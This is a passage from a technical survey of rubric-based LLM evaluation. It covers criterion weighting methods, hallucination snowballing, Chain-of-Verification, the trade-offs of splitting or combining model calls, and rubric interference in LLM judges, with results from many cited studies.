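The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive numbers that the matrix only scales when it multiplies them. They can be found by starting with equal weights, then repeatedly multiplying by the matrix and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The first round gives the row sums 5, 3.5 and 2, which rescale to 0.476, 0.333 and 0.190. The second gives 0.496, 0.310 and 0.194 after rescaling, and further rounds settle at about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. With these weights, the bridge answer, which covers A and C, would score 0.69 instead of 0.67.

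The factor by which the matrix scales these weights is its largest eigenvalue, here 3.054. For K criteria, the eigenvalue equals K if every comparison fits the others perfectly, and exceeds K otherwise. Saaty's consistency index measures the excess, and the consistency ratio divides that index by its average for random matrices of the same size, which is 0.58 for three criteria:

consistency index = (3.054 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 0.027

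consistency ratio = 0.027 / 0.58 ≈ 0.05

The ratio is above zero even though the ranking contains no contradiction. If A is worth twice as much as B, and B twice as much as C, then A should be worth four times as much as C, but ICW can only enter 2. The eigenvector gives compromise weights, and Yang and colleagues prove that these always keep the order of a ranking without contradictions.

A real contradiction produces a much higher value. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the eigenvalue is 3.5 and the consistency ratio is 0.43. All three weights are then equal, because the comparisons favor no criterion overall. The threshold must suit the fixed ratio. With a ratio of 5, the same clean ranking of A over B over C would give weights of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08 and a consistency ratio of 0.25, so a strict threshold would trigger an unnecessary second round.

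The first round uses separate calls. The revision round shows the model its earlier choices together so that it can detect conflicts. The revision prompt includes a warning that these choices may be wrong and an instruction not to invent a preference just to remove a conflict.

### Results on six benchmarks

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. A method is correct if it gives the better response the higher weighted score, and a tie earns half credit. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 set the weights for every method that asks a model for them. The table shows accuracy, and the last column shows the average gain over equal weights in percentage points.

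| Source of weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Chat | Chat-Hard | Precise-IF | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.771 | 0.583 | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.805 | 0.720 | – |
| All numbers in one response | 0.778 | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.731 | 0.802 | 0.723 | 0.2 |
| Coarse levels | 0.782 | 0.604 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.746 | 1.5 |
| Average of several weightings | 0.780 | 0.601 | 0.768 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.756 | 1.5 |
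| Lower weights for overlap | 0.780 | 0.610 | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.815 | 0.744 | 1.7 |
| ICW | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.818 | 0.762 | 2.6 |
| ICW, all pairs in one query | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.758 | 0.747 | 0.803 | 0.755 | 0.9 |
| ICW, no revision | 0.790 | 0.607 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.804 | 0.752 | 1.9 |

Numbers from a single response were barely better than equal weights overall and did worse on RM-Chat and Chat-Hard. Levels and averaging each gained 1.5 points. ICW was the most accurate method on all six benchmarks, beating the best alternative by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have slightly increased its lead. With GPT-4.1, ICW still beat the best alternative on average across four benchmarks at every ratio they tried from 2 upward.

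The version with all pairs in one query is a fairly clean test of separate calls, because it keeps the same comparisons in both orders and the same consistency check, but the model gives all its choices in one response. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below equal weights, and the average gain fell from 2.6 points to 0.9. Without separate calls, pairwise comparison did worse than simple levels. MAPLE, another pairwise method in the test, combines comparisons from several models without checking their consistency, and it gained just under 1 point.

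Separate comparisons are expensive because K criteria need K × (K − 1) calls. That is 6 calls for the bridge example and 182 for a rubric with 14 criteria, or 364 if the revision round runs. GPT-4.1 read an average of 40,000 to 186,000 tokens per prompt, depending on the benchmark. The pipeline makes these calls once per question and can reuse the weights for every answer. A cheaper model may be good enough, since GPT-4.1-mini's weights gave an accuracy of 0.758 on RM-Chat and 0.783 on JudgeBench. For a pipeline that uses each rubric only a few times, assigning levels in a single call gives more than half of the gain.

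### How much weights matter

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In his examples, such as predicting students' grades, adding up standardized predictors with equal weights often worked about as well as fitting the weights to data, and better than experts' overall judgment. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right predictors and knowing whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome.

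Most sensible weights will rank a varied set of answers in nearly the same order. Suppose answers meet each of three criteria equally often. If the criteria are unrelated, scores with weights of 3, 2 and 1 have a correlation of 0.93 with equally weighted scores. If good answers tend to meet all the criteria, so that each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the two sets of scores rises to 0.97.

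The small effect of weights in RACE fits this argument. So does the result of *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which held the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined into a score. Neither grouping the criteria into a hierarchy nor lowering the weights of overlapping ones helped consistently. However, the baseline already had importance scores from 1 to 5, so the result shows that elaborate weights add little to simple ones but leaves open whether equal weights would work just as well.

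The main reply is that Dawes assumed well-chosen predictors, while rubrics often include trivial or overlapping criteria. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, which are naming Paris as the capital of France, including a heading and ending with a friendly closing. A response that meets only the first scores 0.33, while one that names the wrong city but meets the other two scores 0.67. In their other example, a less informative response wins because three criteria reward the same recommendation.

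Pairwise weights do not fully solve the first problem. With a ratio of 2, the correct city would get a weight of 0.50 and the two style criteria 0.25 each, so the responses would tie. Minor criteria of equal weight can together outweigh an essential one whenever there are more of them than the ratio. A veto avoids this. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers training models that answer questions about images, a confirmed violation of a pitfall criterion cancels the response's credit for the other criteria and for the final answer. But one wrong verdict can then cancel a good score, so a veto suits only criteria that the judge decides reliably.

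Overlap between criteria may matter as much as their importance. One method in the table ignores importance and lowers the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. It gained 1.7 points, slightly more than importance levels did. Removing duplicate and trivial points from the list might therefore achieve much of what weights achieve.

Other parts of the pipeline affect accuracy far more than the weights do. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 0.589 when GPT-4.1-mini gave the verdicts and 0.802 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for the source of the criteria. With Qwen 3.8 Max as the judge, replacing human-checked criteria with model-written ones cut accuracy on RubricBench from 0.791 to 0.538, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. No weighting method in either study raised accuracy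 by nearly as much as these differences.

Weights may matter more in training, where a model adapts to the score over many steps. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on rubric scores and measured its length-corrected win rate against reference answers. The rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with ICW. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%. GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the final comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4.1's preferences.

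### Model weights and expert weights

Picking the better response tests weights only indirectly. Yang and colleagues removed any weights that came with their rubrics, so their results do not show whether ICW's weights match those experts would assign. They warn that a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in specialized fields such as health care. None of the studies above tested this directly by having a model and several experts weight the same criteria independently.

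Human grades can supply expert weights for such a test. Rao and Callison-Burch had 1,240 graded answers to four chemistry questions, with human verdicts on each criterion but no record of its point value. They used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the total scores. The weights came out close to 1 or 2 points each, so these graders used a very simple scale. For three of the questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. For the fourth, they explained only 54%, partly because graders had adjusted 51 of the 298 scores by hand.

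*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) derives weights from how well each criterion's scores distinguish between texts, not from judgments of importance. A criterion that almost every text meets would get a low weight, even if failing it were disastrous.

The closest comparison between models and experts concerns sentences instead of criteria. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues) reports a test in which models scored the importance of each sentence in transcripts of company earnings calls from 0 to 1. Experts had marked about 10% of the sentences as important. The researchers used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the scores ranked those sentences above the rest. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.43, GPT-4o mini 0.30 and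 Llama3-8B 0.18. On Chinese customer service conversations, where a random ranking would score 0.27, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69.

All of these models are now old, but the results suggest that agreement on importance varies widely between types of text. GPT-4o mini's score on the earnings calls also fell from 0.30 to 0.12 when its scale was reduced to "important" or "not important". Some of that drop is inevitable, because a yes/no label cannot rank the sentences within each group.

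A point's importance is also related to how reliably judges give verdicts on it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three research systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. Human researchers had set weights of 1 for nice-to-have details, 2 for supporting points and 3 for core findings.

| Weight | Pairs of verdicts | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
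| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The two judges disagreed most on the least important criteria, so giving those criteria less weight also reduces the effect of disputed verdicts. This pattern did not hold for Gemini DeepResearch, the top-ranked of the three systems, for which kappa was lowest on the core criteria, at 0.314. The table compares the judges only with each other, not with human labels.

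A scale from 1 to 3 gives the most important criteria only modest extra weight. In the same rubric, core findings make up 14% of the criteria and 23% of the total weight, so an answer could miss all of them and still score 0.77.

### Guarantees from labeled examples

Kuwahara and colleagues use importance scores to decide which sentences to keep in a summary, with a statistical guarantee from a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose a user wants at least 80% of summaries to keep at least 80% of the important sentences. The procedure needs a calibration set, here 100 documents in which the important sentences already have labels:

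1. A model scores every sentence in the 100 documents for importance.
2. For each document, a program finds the highest cutoff that still keeps at least 80% of the important sentences.
3. The program sorts the 100 cutoffs and takes the 20th lowest.
4. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above that cutoff.

A cutoff at least this high would have been acceptable for about 80% of the calibration documents, and the same should be true of new documents from the same source. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but poor scores lead to longer summaries. For the earnings calls, the program could remove 37% of sentences when Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them, but only 13% when Llama3-8B did. GPT-4o mini, when prompted to keep a given share of the important information, did so in only 55% to 70% of its summaries.

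A key-point pipeline could use this procedure to shorten a deliberately long list, instead of using a fixed limit such as AutoNuggetizer's 20. The guarantee covers the average over many documents, not any single one. It also depends on who labels importance. A doctor and a hospital administrator could label the same notes differently and get different cutoffs.

Pan and colleagues use conformal prediction to weight each criterion by how certain its verdict is. The judge answers the same yes/no question in six wordings, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. A program then compares how much the six answers disagree with one another to the size of the judge's errors on about 2,000 criteria with known answers. If all six answers agree, the criterion gets a weight of 1 before rescaling. If they split four to two, and only 10% of those criteria had an error at least that large, the weight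 is about 0.1.

Such weights do not reflect importance. If the judge were certain about B and C in the bridge example but split four to two in favor of A, the weights would be 0.1 for A and 1 each for B and C. An answer covering A and C would score 1.1 / 2.1 = 0.52, and the nine-month closure (A) would barely affect the score. A pipeline could multiply importance by certainty, but Pan and colleagues did not test this.

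Compared with equal weights and a single wording, certainty weights improved accuracy by 1.5 to 13.4 points in all 15 combinations of three judges and five benchmarks. On RM-Bench with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, accuracy rose from 0.729 to 0.792, while taking the majority of six answers with equal weights reached only 0.736. The method's guarantee limits how often a correct verdict receives a low weight, but not how often a wrong verdict receives a high one. A mistake that the judge repeats across all six wordings therefore receives full weight.

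## Why a separate call can stop a false statement from being repeated

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on everything in its context, including the instructions, the source text and whatever it has already written. A false statement early in the output therefore influences the rest just as a true one would.

In the bridge example, the model might list the invented toll as a key point in a combined call, then give it a weight like any other point because it is already on the list. If the instructions also require evidence, the model may look for a passage that fits the toll instead of checking whether the report mentions one. A fresh call that contains only the report and a question about tolls gives the model no earlier statement to agree with. The model could still answer wrongly, but it would have to invent the toll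 again without that statement to prompt it.

### How one error leads to another

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its usual name, "hallucination snowballing". The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly denied that 9,677 was prime, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so the models often had the knowledge to avoid the error. However, every claim in this test was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.

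Asking the models to reason before answering made them far more accurate. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, about 95% of its explanations contained a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference, which suggests that repeating a call helps less than changing its contents.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a cleaner test by planting errors deliberately. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then had them keep a running sum over many turns. Before a later turn, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous sum, even if that sum was wrong, so an old error did not automatically make a new answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100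 still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect when the history had no errors but also got worse when it did.

Removing the history reduced the problem, but prompting the models to verify their own answers did not fully solve it. For a key-point pipeline, this favors a fresh call over an instruction to "double-check" at the end of a combined call.

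Ordinary prose shows the same pattern. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models write long factual answers from memory and checked each claim by web search. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was more likely to be unsupported too, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model made fewer false claims overall. Its next claim was unsupported about 29% of the time after a supported claim, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

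This correlation does not prove that one error causes the next, because neighboring claims may share a difficult topic. Chakrabarti therefore intervened after an unsupported claim, using a stronger model's probabilities to suppress words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would otherwise have come next. The study does not cover answers based on a supplied source, where the model could use the text to recover from an error.

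### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known attempt to use fresh calls against hallucination is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested mainly on Llama 65B. One model does all the work, without a search engine or source documents:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the facts in it.
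3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

A draft list of politicians born in New York might include Hillary Clinton. The model then generates a question about where she was born, answers it with "Chicago" and removes her from the list.

The paper compares three ways of carrying out the middle steps. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in a single call that also contains the draft. In the two-step version, one call writes the questions and another answers them all without seeing the draft. In the factored version, each question gets its own call, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.

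The table gives results for two kinds of list question. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct.

| Version | Precision, Wikidata lists | Correct names per answer | False names per answer | Precision, Wikipedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

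There were only 56 Wikidata questions, so the averages correspond to small counts. The drafts contained about 33 correct and 165 false names. The joint version left 23 correct and 55 false, the two-step version 21 and 38, and the factored version 21 and 44. Most of the drop in false names therefore came from checking the draft, even when the model could still see it. Hiding the draft removed another 11 to 17 false names, and giving each checking question its own call brought no further gain on this task.

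The checks also removed more than a third of the correct names. A pipeline that used such checks to delete key points would therefore remove some correct points along with the invented ones.

On 418 questions with several short answers, F1 was 0.39 for the draft, 0.46 for the joint version and 0.48 for the factored version. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all correct answers that the model gives. Precision was 0.50 for both the joint and factored versions, so the factored version's advantage came entirely from its higher recall, 0.46 compared with 0.42. Fewer repeated hallucinations should have raised precision, so this result fits the proposed mechanism less well than the list results do.

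For biographies, the share of facts supported by Wikipedia was 55.9% in the drafts, 60.8% with the joint version and 63.7% with the factored version. A fourth version raised it to 71.4% by adding calls that compared each answer with the draft and flagged contradictions. The biggest gain from splitting the work therefore came from having the model answer without the draft and then compare the two. Multiplying these shares by the average number of facts gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per draft, compared with 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported after the fourth version.

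Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the advantage of the two-step and factored versions to hiding the draft, but these versions also use more calls and different prompts. No version made the same number of calls with the draft visible, so the experiment cannot fully separate these causes. The model also had to answer from memory, whereas a judge that extracts key points is given the source.

The wording of a question can bring the error into a separate call. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions that contained the claim. The researchers give examples of ChatGPT agreeing with claims in yes/no questions whether or not they were true. Asking "What charges for drivers does the report mention, if any?" avoids suggesting a toll to the model, as "Does the report mention a toll?" would. The measured difference is small,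 but the wording is easy to change.

### Newer models and reasoning models

Two papers from 2026 build on the method. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* adapts it to mathematics and uses the factored version as a baseline because this version keeps a model from repeating its first line of reasoning. *Do I Really Know?* trains models to check their own facts without a chain of separate prompts, and reports fewer hallucinations with little loss of coverage. Neither result shows how much hiding the draft helps a current model.

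Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may need this protection less. When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing a pattern. Another explanation they offer is that Qwen3 drops its earlier reasoning from the conversation, and its new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

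If the second explanation is right, these models were already treating each turn much like a separate call. That would help less in a call that combines extraction and weighting, because the model has to use its own list to assign the weights. The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that increased by one at each step stayed reliable where the running sum had failed.

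A shorter context may help a reasoning model even when the text left out contains no errors. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that long additional input made two models check their own work less often. The researchers then took identical reasoning from the models and added an instruction to check everything again, which improved the answers more when the long input was absent.

### When a combined call does better

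Receipts provide the clearest evidence against splitting. In *Joint Extraction Matters*, Loem and Hosaka (2025) had three models read images of receipts and forms, with either one call per field or one call for all fields. On one receipt, the subtotal was 43.636, the total 48.000 and the cash payment 50.000. The model gave 43.636 for all three in separate calls but got every field right in a combined call, probably because the question about the total showed that the subtotal was a different number.

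The combined call was at least slightly better for every model on every dataset. The share of receipts with all fields correct rose from 0.40 to 0.71 for Llama-3.2-11B but only from 0.96 to 0.98 for GPT-4o. On the forms, GPT-4o improved from 0.79 to 0.97.

Loem and Hosaka then tested whether related fields were responsible. For each field, they chose two others that predicted it well and two that hardly predicted it. They measured how well the fields predicted it with R², which is 1 when a linear formula gives the field exactly and 0 when the formula is no help. The table shows the accuracy for the target field, first with separate calls and then with a combined call.

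| Target field | Other fields in the call | R² | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Subtotal, total | 0.99 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.80 |
| Tax | Change, menu types | 0.05 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Cash | Total, change | 0.95 | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.86 |
| Cash | Change, menu types | 0.02 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.60 |
| Change | Total, cash | 0.98 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.92 |
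| Change | Subtotal, tax | 0.04 | 0.84 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

Related fields always helped, while unrelated fields made little difference or did harm. Both kinds of combined call asked for three fields, so the number of fields cannot explain the gain. Some outputs show how the related fields helped, with Llama calculating the change by subtracting the total from the cash payment. This is a useful check if the total is right, but if the model has misread the total, it will get the change wrong too.

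*JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence for combining steps. It describes a system for checking answers against web searches, in which one model extracts each claim and writes a search query for it in the same output. This worked better than extracting claims and writing queries in separate steps. However, the researchers had trained the combined model on 1,800 carefully filtered examples, while the separate steps used a different model with ordinary prompts, so some or all of the gain could have come from the training.

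How Xu and colleagues filtered those examples is more informative. They showed a model each claim without the others to test whether it made sense on its own, because other claims could supply context it lacked. To test whether the claims covered everything in the answer, they showed the model all of them together, since nobody can judge coverage from a single claim.

*RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on 20 US state documents about PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. In joint extraction, GPT-4o gave each value and its supporting passage together. In sequential extraction, one call extracted the values and a second call, given those values, found the supporting passages.

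| | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with valid output | 19 | 18 |
| Share of regulations found | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| F1 for finding regulations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Average score for values | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Average score for passages | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Sequential extraction found more regulations, perhaps because the first call had less to write about each one. The tax-court study in the section on extraction also found that listing items first and adding details later suited long documents. Joint extraction had the better average for values, but each method's average covers only the regulations it found, and the additional ones that sequential extraction found may have been harder to describe. With 46 regulations in total, neither difference is strong evidence. The researchers also tried a separate prompt for each general field, such as a document's date or status. This brought no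 clear overall advantage, and they concluded that most fields needed more context.

Very fine splitting also did poorly for the number of calls it needed in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026). With Gemini 1.5 Pro, 83 calls per invoice reached an F1 of 95.5%, compared with 97.6% for a single call that included three worked examples. The two tests covered different invoice layouts, so the two-point gap may not be meaningful. The examples clearly mattered, since a single call without any reached only 78.4%. Splitting did help with some of the most difficult fields.

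In summarization, the benefit of splitting the work into two calls depends on the document and the measure. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had models pick out important sentences and then write a summary from them, in either one call or two. They measured accuracy with SummaC, which tests whether the document supports the summary's sentences, and with FActScore, which checks individual facts. On long government reports, two calls raised SummaC scores for all three models (from 46.5 to 65.7 for Qwen3-8B). FActScore rose for both Qwen models but fell from 88.5 to 83.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. On meeting transcripts, SummaC scores were slightly lower with two calls for every model. The two-call summaries were also longer, by almost half for Llama on the government reports, which makes the scores harder to compare.

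### When to split

A simple calculation reconciles the two sets of results. Suppose a model answers two questions, and its first answer is wrong with probability e. In a combined call, the second answer is wrong with probability a if the first was wrong, and with probability b if the first was right. The second answer's overall error rate is:

combined error = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Splitting helps when s, the error rate of a separate call for the second question, is lower than the combined error. The table shows three invented cases.

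| Case | e | a | b | Combined error | Separate error (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right first answer gives no help | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A right first answer helps a lot | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| It helps a lot but is wrong more often | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Separate calls are better when a wrong answer can cause an error in the next one and a right answer would help little. This is true of the politicians in the Chain-of-Verification lists, since knowing one person's birthplace hardly helps with another's. A combined call is better when the answers constrain each other, as on a receipt, and the model usually gets the first one right. In the last two rows, the two methods do equally well when the first answer is wrong about 14% of the time.

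A pipeline can include shared context in every separate call, as the pairwise weighting method in the previous section does with the full rubric. Receipts are harder to split, because each separate call already included the whole image, but not the other fields or the model's answers to them.

The first list of key points is best drafted in a single call, because the model has to compare points to choose the main ones and avoid duplicates. Very long sources may need several passes. Separate calls work well for checking whether the source supports each point, since the answer for one point rarely depends on another. It is less clear whether many criteria should be judged together or separately, because some are related and others are not.

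### Errors passed from stage to stage

A separate call does not stop a false statement from being repeated if the statement is in its input. Suppose a pipeline extracts a false toll in one call, weights the list of points in a second and judges the answer in a third, and only the first call includes the report. In the second call, the model finds the toll on the list and gives it a weight of 2. In the third, it correctly marks the toll as unmet because the answer does not mention one. Neither later call adds a mistake, but the false point lowers the answer's score from 0.67 to 0.50.

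Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how often errors were detected at different stages of a pipeline that turned company filings into financial reports. One model call extracted figures, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote the report and a fourth reviewed it. Only the first had access to the filings. The researchers altered 346 figures after the first stage. In one example, a false figure for Boeing's costs led to a false growth rate and then to a paragraph about supply problems, which the fourth call approved as well reasoned. GPT-4o, without access to the correct figures, flagged 72.0% of the errors right after the first stage but only 50.9% in the final reports.

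The researchers then used a program to compare the figures with reference data. Without any check, 60.7% of the errors remained, compared with 58.4% with a check after the last stage and 16.2% with a check after every stage. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the final check could only report errors, while the earlier ones passed corrections to the next stage, so much of the difference comes from whether the errors could be corrected after the check. A final check followed by a rewrite would have been a fairer comparison.

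The result still supports checking early, since the check after the first stage caught 75.4% of the errors and all the checks together caught 76.9%. However, early checks lowered the reports' quality score from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next stage left out the corrected value as well as the false one.

A key-point pipeline can apply this to its extracted list by making one call per key point, with the source and an open question, before it assigns any weights. In JointCQ, the model that compared claims with search results agreed with human labels on 91.4% of 93 claims, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the main weakness lay in the earlier steps. The pipeline should set aside points that fail the check for a second look instead of deleting them automatically, because Chain-of-Verification removed many correct names along with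 the false ones.

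## Judging criteria together or one at a time

When a judge checks an answer against a rubric, its verdict on one criterion should not depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. If the bridge answer states the nine-month closure, the judge should mark A as met whether the prompt lists A alone, lists A, B and C, or lists them in another order. Let J(x, R)[r] be the verdict on criterion r when the judge reads answer x with rubric R. The property is then:

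J(x, R)[r] = J(x, R′)[r] for any two rubrics R and R′ that contain r

Like run-to-run reliability, this property concerns consistency, not accuracy.

In a combined call, the model judges criterion C after reading A and B and writing its verdicts on them, so nothing ensures that its verdict on C is independent of them. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) provided early evidence of this problem. GPT-4 scored summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one output, and the earlier scores biased the later ones. Its coherence scores correlated less well with expert ratings when coherence came later in the order.

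### Four tests for interference

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for a change in a judge's verdict on one criterion caused by the other criteria in the list. It describes four tests, each of which changes only the other criteria and keeps the answer and the criterion being judged the same.

| Test | Change to the list | Verdicts compared |
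|---|---|---|
| Expansion | From one criterion to many | Separate and combined |
| Subsetting | From a small list to a larger one that contains it | In the small and the large list |
| Reordering | Same criteria, different order | Across random orders |
| Unrelated criteria | Adds criteria written for other conversations | Before and after the addition |

The researchers tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations with yes/no criteria, ResearchQA has scientific questions with criteria scored on a five-level scale, and FLASK has general answers scored from 1 to 5 on three skills. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of individual verdicts that matched, and the second is the percentage of samples in which every verdict matched.

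| Test | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 88.7 / 36 | 72.0 / 25 | 70.1 / 41 |
| Reordering | 90.0 / 42 | 74.0 / 22 | 70.3 / 45 |
| Unrelated criteria | 89.2 / 42 | 72.6 / 20 | 69.4 / 43 |

Reordering a list changed almost as many verdicts as switching from separate calls to a combined one, so position in the list probably causes much of the disagreement.

### How small shifts add up

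On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them together or one at a time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.775. Human raters agree with each other about as well on yes/no criteria. But all the verdicts matched in only 18 of the 50 test conversations (36%).

Both figures can be true because a single changed verdict stops the whole list from matching. If each verdict matches with probability p, independently of the others, all n verdicts match with probability pⁿ. The researchers also ran combined calls with two, four and eight criteria, and the results for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench fit this formula closely.

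| Criteria in the call | Single verdicts that matched | Samples with every verdict matching | pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.796 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 0.882 | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| 8 | 0.884 | 0.350 | 0.373 |

The match rate for single verdicts hardly changed with the length of the list, so on HealthBench the damage came from small shifts spread over many criteria. On ResearchQA, the shifts also grew with the list. The average gap between the separate and combined scores rose from 0.203 levels with two criteria to 0.335 with four and 0.362 with eight.

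Total scores are somewhat steadier than verdicts on individual criteria, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Qwen3-32B's two totals for each ResearchQA answer differed by 2.34 points on average but had a correlation of 0.906. Interference of this size matters less for ranking many answers than for telling a developer which criteria one answer failed.

### What passes between criteria

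In an example from FLASK, Qwen3-14B's scores and explanations changed when it judged the criteria together instead of separately. The question asks for the term that fits a definition, and the answer is "business ethics management", with no proper citation. In separate calls, the model scored the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. In a combined call, it gave scores of 4, 2 and 4. When judging factuality separately, it accepted the concept as accurate but noted the lack of a citation. In the combined call, it claimed that the answer offered no factual evidence at all.

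Both sets of scores add up to 10, so an unweighted total would not show the two changes. If factuality had a weight of 3 and each other skill a weight of 1, the weighted average would fall from 3.2 to 2.8. The example does not show which scores are right.

The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier piece of text when producing the next token. In ten ResearchQA samples, when Qwen3-14B analysed a criterion, 62% of its attention went to the earlier words of that analysis and about 4% to each analysis of another criterion. In the second analysis, 17% went to the first. These figures are consistent with one verdict influencing another, but the sample is small and attention alone does not prove influence.

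More direct evidence comes from a related setting, in which one call contains many items to judge instead of many criteria. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade social media comments for harm and student answers for correctness, in batches of 25. They replaced part of the model's context just before it wrote a verdict. Replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the text of the other items changed 9% to 26%. A prompt that hides earlier verdicts but still lists the other items would therefore remove only part of the effect.

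### Why reruns do not remove interference

The models in the interference study gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers reran evaluations with different random seeds. If a combined call marks B as met partly because it has just marked A as met, further runs of the same call will usually repeat the error, so a majority vote will not remove it. The study's discussion of limitations links the 98% to separate verdicts, so combined verdicts may vary more. Even so, random variation of 2% or less could not explain why 11% to 30% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed between modes.

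Changing the order between runs should help more than repeating an identical call, because it varies one source of the interference. Xie and Alanwar found that moving an item to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions. When they graded each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, 52% to 60% of those changes remained. Averaging over different batches does not reliably recover the verdict an item gets when judged alone either, since the majority of 15 random batches still disagreed with it on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions. The remaining difference is a consistent effect of judging items together, so more votes will not remove it.

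### Which mode is more accurate?

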